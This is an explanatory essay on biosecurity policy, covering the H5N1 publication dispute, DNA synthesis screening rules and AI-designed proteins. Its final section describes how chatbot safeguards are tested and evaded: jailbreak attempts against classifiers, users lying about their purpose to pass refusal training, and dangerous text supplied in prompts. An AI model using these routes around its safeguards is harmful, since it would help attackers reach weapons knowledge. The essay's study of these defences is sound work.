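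In 2011 two teams found that modified versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

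The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to censor. The journals were willing to consider redacting the papers, but *Science* wanted the government to find a way to give the full results to scientists who needed them.

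In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted a year. In February a WHO meeting, made up mostly of flu specialists, concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would do more good than redacting them. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12–6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

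### What each side expected from withholding the details

The board thought the general finding was enough to warn governments that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus. The details would add little to the warning but might save a hostile government or a skilled group much of the work. A pandemic could kill so many people that the board was willing to slow some legitimate research to make one slightly less likely. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

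Supporters of full publication thought that redaction would keep the details from people who needed them and might not stop others from getting them. Health laboratories in countries with infected poultry wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and some of those countries had supplied the virus samples that made such research possible. Skilled virologists might work out the missing details themselves. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts.

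The two sides also disagreed about how useful the details were for monitoring. Knowing which changes to look for helps only if somebody collects samples from poultry, sequences them promptly and acts on the result. In many affected countries this happened slowly or not at all. The case for publication was therefore weaker in 2012 than it would be if monitoring improved.

The board changed its mind for several reasons. The revised papers made the danger clearer, and Fouchier explained in his that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died from it. The board also heard new evidence that the findings could help with monitoring. The government, meanwhile, had not found a practical way to share the details with only some scientists. American export rules exempt research intended for open publication, so a partly secret paper could have lost the exemption and become harder to send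 abroad, even to a health ministry.

Redaction could not have concealed the most basic finding, that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, which newspapers had reported months before the board voted. Bostrom calls this kind of information an idea hazard. The dispute also created what he calls an attention hazard, because millions of people learned from it that two unpublished papers might explain how to start a pandemic. The process delayed publication of the details by roughly half a year. Nobody is publicly known to have misused them since, though such attacks are rare in any case.

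### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, which is based in Washington. European Union rules on dual-use exports, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, cover information about making certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. Fouchier applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days.

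Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court, citing exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the work had a practical aim and so wasn't basic research, and that the paper went beyond what was already public, even though the individual techniques were known.

The government defended the licence as part of its duty to stop the spread of biological weapons. Virologists replied that under the court's reading, officials could hold up almost any useful paper on a listed pathogen, and that a scientist in a country with a looser reading could publish the same result without asking permission. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had already received its licence and had nothing left to gain from its challenge.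 The court didn't decide whether scientists need permission to publish such work.

The American encryption rules of the 1990s let people export encryption code in a book but not on a disk. The Dutch requirement went further, because it applied to the scientific paper itself. It also came only after the experiment was finished and an audience had heard the main result.

### Restricting the experiments

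A government that pays for research can intervene earlier by refusing to fund the experiment. In October 2014 the United States paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

The rules have since become much stricter. In July 2026 the White House released a policy on high-risk life sciences research that prohibits seven categories of what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) says these include experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as recreating the 1918 flu virus. The ban also covers making mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. The lead scientist on each project carries much of the responsibility for complying.

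Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for a group that campaigns against risky research, mostly welcomes the policy. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support.

Stopping an experiment avoids the problem of what to do with its results. But it also gives up whatever those results would have taught people trying to prevent a pandemic, and a team funded by another government can still run the experiment. Redaction was at least meant to keep the findings available to people who could use them well.

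The policy treats computer work more leniently. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies when researchers plan to use a computer-generated design to create or modify an agent that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. Purely computational research, including building models that could design new biological agents, is prohibited only if it involves an "entity of concern", such as one from a country of concern. An interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

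### How a supplier screens an order

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds and which scientists write as letters. A customer who wants a piece of DNA, or of its relative RNA, sends a company the letters in order. The company makes the molecule and posts it. Synthesis screening takes place between the order and the delivery:

1. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match with something dangerous is called a sequence of concern.
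2. **Customer check.** The company verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy the sequence. A university laboratory that has published on a virus is easier to verify than a new company with a rented mailbox.
3. **Review.** If the software flags an order, a member of staff looks at the match, the customer's institution and the intended use, and may ask for more information.
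4. **Decision.** The company fills the order, delays it or refuses it. It may also report the order to the authorities.
5. **Records.** The company keeps details of the order, so that investigators can trace it later.

Most of the software's false alarms reflect a real biological relationship. A dangerous bacterium shares many of its genes for basic cell functions with harmless relatives, so a match may show only that the customer is working on one of those relatives. This is a large part of why the process needs a human reviewer who knows some biology. An unrelated order almost never matches a dangerous sequence by chance, because there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 nucleotides.

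The customer check works best against outsiders, but the people most able to use a dangerous sequence often work at respectable institutions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone in his position would have passed most checks, and he had access to the bacterium without ordering anything. Records offer some protection, because an insider who expects investigators to trace an order has a reason not to place it.

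Screening also costs money. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, says screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. Companies that screen may also lose sales to rivals that don't.

### From synthetic poliovirus to a condition of funding

In 2002, Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at Stony Brook University in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, using DNA ordered from a company. Until then, keeping a virus out of people's hands had mostly meant guarding samples of it. The smallpox virus, for example, officially exists in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, but its genome has been public since the 1990s. Wimmer's result meant that controlling the supply of DNA could become as important as guarding laboratory samples.

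The team were expert virologists, and poliovirus has a short genome of about 7,500 nucleotides. The smallpox genome is roughly 25 times as long. Still, the result led people to ask who was checking the orders. In 2006 the *Guardian* showed that the checks were patchy by having a short, altered fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in London.

In 2009, before the US government proposed guidance, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. In November 2009 the US Department of Health and Human Services published its proposals in *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*. It issued the final version in 2010. The guidance was voluntary and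 covered orders of at least 200 nucleotides.

The department later widened its advice to cover shorter orders, customers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the newer guidance recommends checking everyone who receives a sequence of concern, including anyone the original customer passes it on to.

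The first binding requirement came in April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers mainly had to attest to their own compliance. They could post a statement on a public website or give it to the customer and the funding agency, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

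In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Meanwhile, suppliers had to prepare for rules that might never apply. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that from 13 October companies would have to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if they didn't resemble anything on a government list. The official guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The White House replaced the whole framework about three weeks after 13 October.

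Pressure for a law had also been growing. On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Martin Hellman, who co-invented the public-key encryption that the American government later tried to keep from spreading, also signed. The letter argues that AI may substantially weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept people from making biological weapons, and that screening is one of the least restrictive ways to respond.

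The signatories from AI companies were asking for rules that would mostly bind others. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* lists as an advantage that the rules would burden DNA suppliers and place very little burden on AI development. This is a reason to be a little wary of the AI companies' enthusiasm, but many suppliers want the rules too. They have their own interest in a binding rule, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen.

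### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explain how the policy works in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another organisation, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

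- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. It will also send test orders to see whether suppliers and their software catch them. The testing is the main improvement on the 2024 framework, under which a supplier with poor software could make the same public statement as one with good software. Companies that run the screening software must now report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they can't resolve.

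Benchtop synthesizers get their own rules, because a laboratory that owns one doesn't have to order each piece of DNA. The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. New York's planned rules for 3D printers rely on the same idea. DNA is easier to check in one respect, because screeners start with a large collection of known dangerous sequences and can improve the software as they learn of new ones. Customers are also mostly laboratories, which are fewer and easier to inspect than homes with a printer.

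Buyers who violate the rules can lose their grant funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed money. NTI points out that the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

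The scientists 王 cites found several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT is concerned about orders shorter than 50 nucleotides, especially when a customer splits them among suppliers so that no company sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require it. Gronvall also notes that people can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA made from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

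The largest gap is that companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal money can still buy from any supplier. Officials are supposed to implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but the policy gives them no way to enforce this. A supplier with some federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with none has little reason to start. The checks are therefore most reliable for customers such as university scientists, who are probably among the buyers that least worry the government.

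### The two bills in Congress

A law could cover buyers whom the government doesn't fund. In January 2026, Senators Cotton, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). It would give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or sells the equipment for making it, to people in the United States.

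| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions covered | Purchases with a link to federal life sciences funding | Sales to anyone in the United States |
| Shortest order to screen | 50 nucleotides | Not specified |
| Records | At least eight years | No explicit requirement |
| Testing | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | Audits, plus test orders at random intervals |
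| Main penalty | The buyer loses funding | The supplier pays up to $500,000 (individuals) or $750,000 (others) |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

The bill would also let suppliers submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy but can detect when one order has been divided into several. This would help with Esvelt's concern if enough suppliers take part and the screening covers short enough pieces of DNA.

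To limit the burden on ordinary science, suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. Clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. Faster review makes sense for most buyers, but it also makes it easier for a malicious employee of a trusted institution to obtain dangerous DNA, so the records of those orders would matter more.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties. It appears to be the bill from Representatives Pfluger and Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants Congress to combine them. Its preferred law would require the Commerce Department to write the rules and NIST to test the software, including against sequences designed by AI. It would also cover DNA resellers and American suppliers' sales to customers abroad. S. 3741 leaves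 out those sales and mentions resellers only in connection with equipment.

Neither bill can become law after the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is reintroduced. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Until a law passes, the United States has only NSTM-6, which a later president could rewrite without Congress's approval.

### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

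Most screening software checks for similarity to sequences already known to be dangerous. AI tools can now design proteins whose sequences differ greatly from natural ones but which may still do the same job. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, and colleagues tested whether the software would detect such proteins.

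The researchers chose 72 proteins of concern and used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions. They ran the genetic sequences for these versions through four screening programs that DNA suppliers use. They used other software to estimate which versions were most likely to keep the original protein's function. They did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins.

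The programs recognised the natural proteins well but were much less reliable with the altered ones, and some missed many more than others. Wittmann's team told the developers before publishing, and most developers updated their software. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* stresses that companies had shipped the fixes before the team's paper appeared, and that such software will need regular updates, which somebody has to fund.

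The 3% that got through are hard to interpret. An attacker needs only one working version, so even a small gap could matter. But he wouldn't know which versions work without making and testing them, and the study's estimates of function came from software and may be too high or too low. The study is better evidence that screening had a weakness developers could quickly reduce than of how much danger remains.

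The authors described the problem and the results openly but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. People who want access must say who they are and what they intend to do, and the conditions are stricter for more sensitive material.

The American board wanted this kind of managed access for the H5N1 papers but couldn't arrange it. It was easier in 2025 partly because a suitable organisation existed, and partly because fewer people needed the restricted material. A few dozen screening developers and researchers could make good use of Wittmann's data, few enough for an organisation to check. The H5N1 details were potentially useful to health laboratories all over the world, which would have made it much harder to check recipients and keep the details secret.

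AI design has advanced since then. In August 2026 *Science* published work by Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, that used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times notes that these viruses could help develop treatments. A design still has to become a physical molecule before it can infect anything, and the Congressional Research Service adds that many AI-generated designs may not work.

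American rules mostly apply when someone turns a design into a molecule. NSTM-6 gives duties to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the companies that develop AI models or biological design tools. The July research policy does not restrict most purely computational work. A scientist can therefore design a virus on a computer without breaking either policy, but may need permission or a verified supplier to make it. This spares much harmless research from restrictions, but relies heavily on screeners to recognise dangerous designs in the orders they receive, including designs from biological models that anyone can download.

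Some supporters of screening are less confident about this than they used to be. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, welcomed NSTM-6 the day after its release. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because there are new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces, and that many current protocols may need further patches because of more capable AI agents. They are working on better software and checks for shorter pieces, and say they would shift their efforts elsewhere if screening became too easy to defeat. They also want checks on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens, so that less depends on screening DNA orders.

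### Suppliers that don't screen

Screening by most suppliers may achieve little if an attacker can find one that doesn't screen. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had shipped them. Such fragments are legal to own and can't infect anyone by themselves, but the orders were meant to raise suspicion, and hardly any of them did.

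Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want the remaining weak suppliers to be hard to identify. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and a screening supplier catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. An attacker who picks one supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the order through, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening altogether.

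| What the attacker knows and risks | Chance of getting an order through |
|---|---|
| Tries one random supplier, and a refusal leads to an arrest | 28% |
| Tries up to five random suppliers, and refusals have no consequences | 81% |
| Knows which suppliers don't screen | 100% |

Suppliers therefore need to report refused orders to somebody who can act on them. In the example, a reliable report to the police helps more than a large improvement in the software. The reports that NSTM-6 requires could serve this purpose within the United States, though the police would have to investigate quickly and most flagged customers would be innocent. The last row of the table also gives a reason for secrecy in a system that mainly controls materials. Publishing the results of every supplier's test would help honest customers choose a careful supplier, but it would also show an attacker which suppliers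 to use.

Many suppliers are outside American jurisdiction. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and warns that customers could send orders to countries with looser rules. The figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't show what share of orders they fill or how many screen them. ChinaTalk wants the United States and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI, since neither country has much reason to want unscreened orders.

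Trade may do more than diplomacy to spread American screening standards. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt these standards to keep selling to American customers. S. 3741 would strengthen this incentive by covering every sale into the United States, although the government might struggle to collect damages from a foreign company with no American assets. Suppliers that sell only within their own region would not have this incentive. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. As one safeguard, she recommends building up an independent screening industry, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of developing it.

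Benchtop machines could eventually make the location of suppliers less important. A laboratory that owns one can make DNA itself instead of ordering it, and older machines work without authorisation. Monrad and colleagues consider securing these machines necessary to their plan, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

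## Language models that answer dangerous questions

A large language model is an AI system that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to write replies to users. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Someone who can't find instructions, or can't follow them, can ask a chatbot for help. In the formula from the first section, this could raise both the chance of having the instructions and the chance of carrying them out successfully.

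The companies that run chatbots can refuse to answer a question or keep a record of it. They can't do much about materials, so nearly all of their controls are on information.

### Library or tutor

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, think the main risk from language models is that they can explain dangerous information to almost anyone, step by step, as a tutor would. They accept that the information exists elsewhere. People who think the danger is exaggerated often compare a chatbot to a library, since most of the information it can provide is already public.

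A chatbot can be either, depending on the kind of help a person asks for:

| Kind of help | What the user gets | Information or skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A published fact or method | Information |
| Explanation | The same material in simpler terms, with answers to follow-up questions | Information, plus some of what a teacher adds |
| Adaptation | A method changed to suit the user's equipment and supplies | Replaces some expert judgement |
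| Troubleshooting | Likely reasons why an attempt failed | Replaces some experience |
| Planning | An order of work, with times and costs | Replaces some organising skill |

None of this replaces hands-on experience. Troubleshooting also depends on the user noticing what went wrong and describing it accurately, which takes skill.

Language models go furthest beyond what a library offers when they adapt a method. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the company's GPT-5 model suggested changes to a standard method of copying DNA that made it 79 times as efficient. No book contained the improved version. But this was a benign experiment in a working laboratory, and it doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same advice.

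Because a chatbot answers one person at a time, the company running it, unlike a publisher, could in principle turn away a dangerous user and keep serving the rest. The teacher in Eugene Volokh's example has the same option, but she knows her students, while the company may have hundreds of millions of users and know little about any of them.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether chatbots replace skill comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had the same four-hour lesson in using the models.

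The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff gave each person a goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The judges didn't know which group had produced the results.

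The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in August, near the end. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
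| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the core sequence could easily have arisen by chance. Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant, and comparing people by attendance loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete it. With the completion rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

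A statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. It gave a 95% probability that the true multiplier was between 0.74, a drop of about a quarter, and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The probability that access raised the success rate at all was 85.5%. If 20% of novices would normally manage a task, the central estimate implies that about 28% would manage it with a chatbot.

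In the same analysis, the estimated gain for the whole core sequence was only 1.32, with a similarly wide interval. Compounding 1.42 over the three core tasks would wrongly give a nearly threefold gain. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

Other results also suggested that the models helped. The group using them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and completed the cell task about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did no better at that task than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a description.

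The trial provides little evidence about later models. Even for mid-2025 models, Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to find, but they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A patient attacker would not face these restrictions.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. They presumably thought that other obstacles would stop most of the people who gained the skill from carrying out an attack.

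### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Hardly anyone disputes that most novices failed, but there is disagreement about why. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which began with a puzzle that a person could solve entirely on a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them.

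In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the correct pieces. Since only 12 went on to succeed, the rest seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their final attempts:

| Stage of the DNA task, model group | People |
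|---|---|
| Assigned to use models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct pieces | 33 |
| Also used the correct method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognized the bad advice may also have been better at the practical work. Still, much of the failure came from wrong information rather than poor practical skill.

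This matters because developers can fix errors in information much more easily. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. However, they tested only the advice, not whether novices given better advice would finish the work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose account of the Soviet anthrax programme appeared in the first section, doubts that better chatbots will change much. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that a novice can't tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect advice provides only explicit knowledge. A method that works in one laboratory may fail in another because the water or the equipment is different, and adjusting it takes experience. Growing a pathogen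 is also only one stage of making a weapon, and the later stages need other skills and usually a team.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar case about laboratory work, comparing biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone more experienced. By contrast, the Belfer Center at Harvard says that language models and other software can help substitute for tacit knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the tacit-knowledge barrier is ending.

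Some of these arguments depend on how good the models are. A novice's inability to spot errors matters less as the errors become rarer. The need to adjust a method to local conditions will probably shrink too, if a user can send photographs and results and get useful suggestions. The 2025 trial didn't test this very well, because 40% of the model group never uploaded an image.

The trial also produced results that fit poorly with each side's view. Growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on skill that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. But most of the people who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed. The need for tacit knowledge seems to be a real obstacle, but its size varies a lot from task to task, and experts aren't very good at guessing where it is largest.

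Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about the later stages is the hardest to answer with the trial's results, because the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project or make a weapon. The point is strongest for agents such as anthrax, which somebody has to produce in quantity and spread, and may be weaker for a disease that passes from person to person.

### What novices and experts can do at a computer

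Language models help much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without models, and the novices with models beat them on three.

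The comparison with experts may slightly overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them. Novices sometimes made the models' answers worse, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that beginners can't judge the advice they get.

The models in this study, like those in the laboratory trial, came mostly from the first half of 2025. The difference between the fourfold effect on a computer and the effect of about 1.4-fold in the laboratory therefore comes mainly from the tasks, though the two studies also measured success differently. This difference suggests that a high score on a written biology test is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with cells and DNA.

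People who already have laboratory skills are far fewer than novices, but each is much closer to being able to do harm, and they may gain more from a model. Anthropic tested this in 2026 by asking biologists with doctorates to plan work relevant to a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that for an organisation with its own scientists, AI amplifies expertise instead of replacing it.

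### Developers' own judgements

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The main public evidence about those models comes from the companies that sell them.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of its policy, defines a CB-1 model as one that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use existing weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

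| Model | Anthropic's judgement in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably crosses CB-1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1; doesn't cross CB-2, but the judgement is much less clear than for earlier models |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as CB-1, with the same protections as Opus 5 |

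Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, which means that it applies the protections for that level. It may do so without proof that the model would enable a novice to build a weapon. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025, when, as a precaution, it began treating some of its models as highly capable in biology. These judgements are consistent with the laboratory trial because they concern later models and are meant to err on the side of caution.

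According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to be about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new wording, in place by late May 2026, requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may have been one, but the new test sounds harder to meet. Two weeks later the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged it to be below CB-2. Outsiders cannot easily check such a judgement when the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides what to publish.

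### Refusals, classifiers and filtered training data

Companies can restrict dangerous answers at several points between collecting the training data and replying to a user.

| Control | When it acts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Before the model learns anything | The ability to use dangerous text that someone supplies |
| Refusal training | During training | Most of the dangerous knowledge |
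| Classifiers | At each question and answer | Any harmful answer the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Managed access | Before a user gets a sensitive answer | Misuse by people who pass the check |

In refusal training, developers show a model many examples of harmful requests and reward it for declining them. The model learns to take account of how a request looks, including any explanation the user gives. But the user can lie. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers this the central weakness, because the only evidence about the user's purpose comes from the user.

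A classifier is a separate program that reads the question, the answer or both, and stops the exchange if it detects prohibited material. Developers can update it without retraining the main model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested classifiers with 10,000 artificial attempts to get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Someone who can keep trying may still get through, so a low failure rate helps most when the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI now offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a single technique that reliably defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

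Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Wybitul notes that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. Filtering avoids this problem by removing the relevant documents before training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, is the most thorough public test of filtering training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For some of the models, they first used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without measurably reducing their ability in unrelated areas. Later attempts to teach them the missing material largely failed, which matters most for models that people can download and alter.

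But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when O'Brien and colleagues included it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore does more to keep a model from supplying dangerous information than to keep it from explaining information the user already has. Someone who has a paper he can't understand could give it to the model and ask for an explanation. A filtered model might explain it less well, but that depends on how much general biology the model knows, and a useful model has to know a lot.

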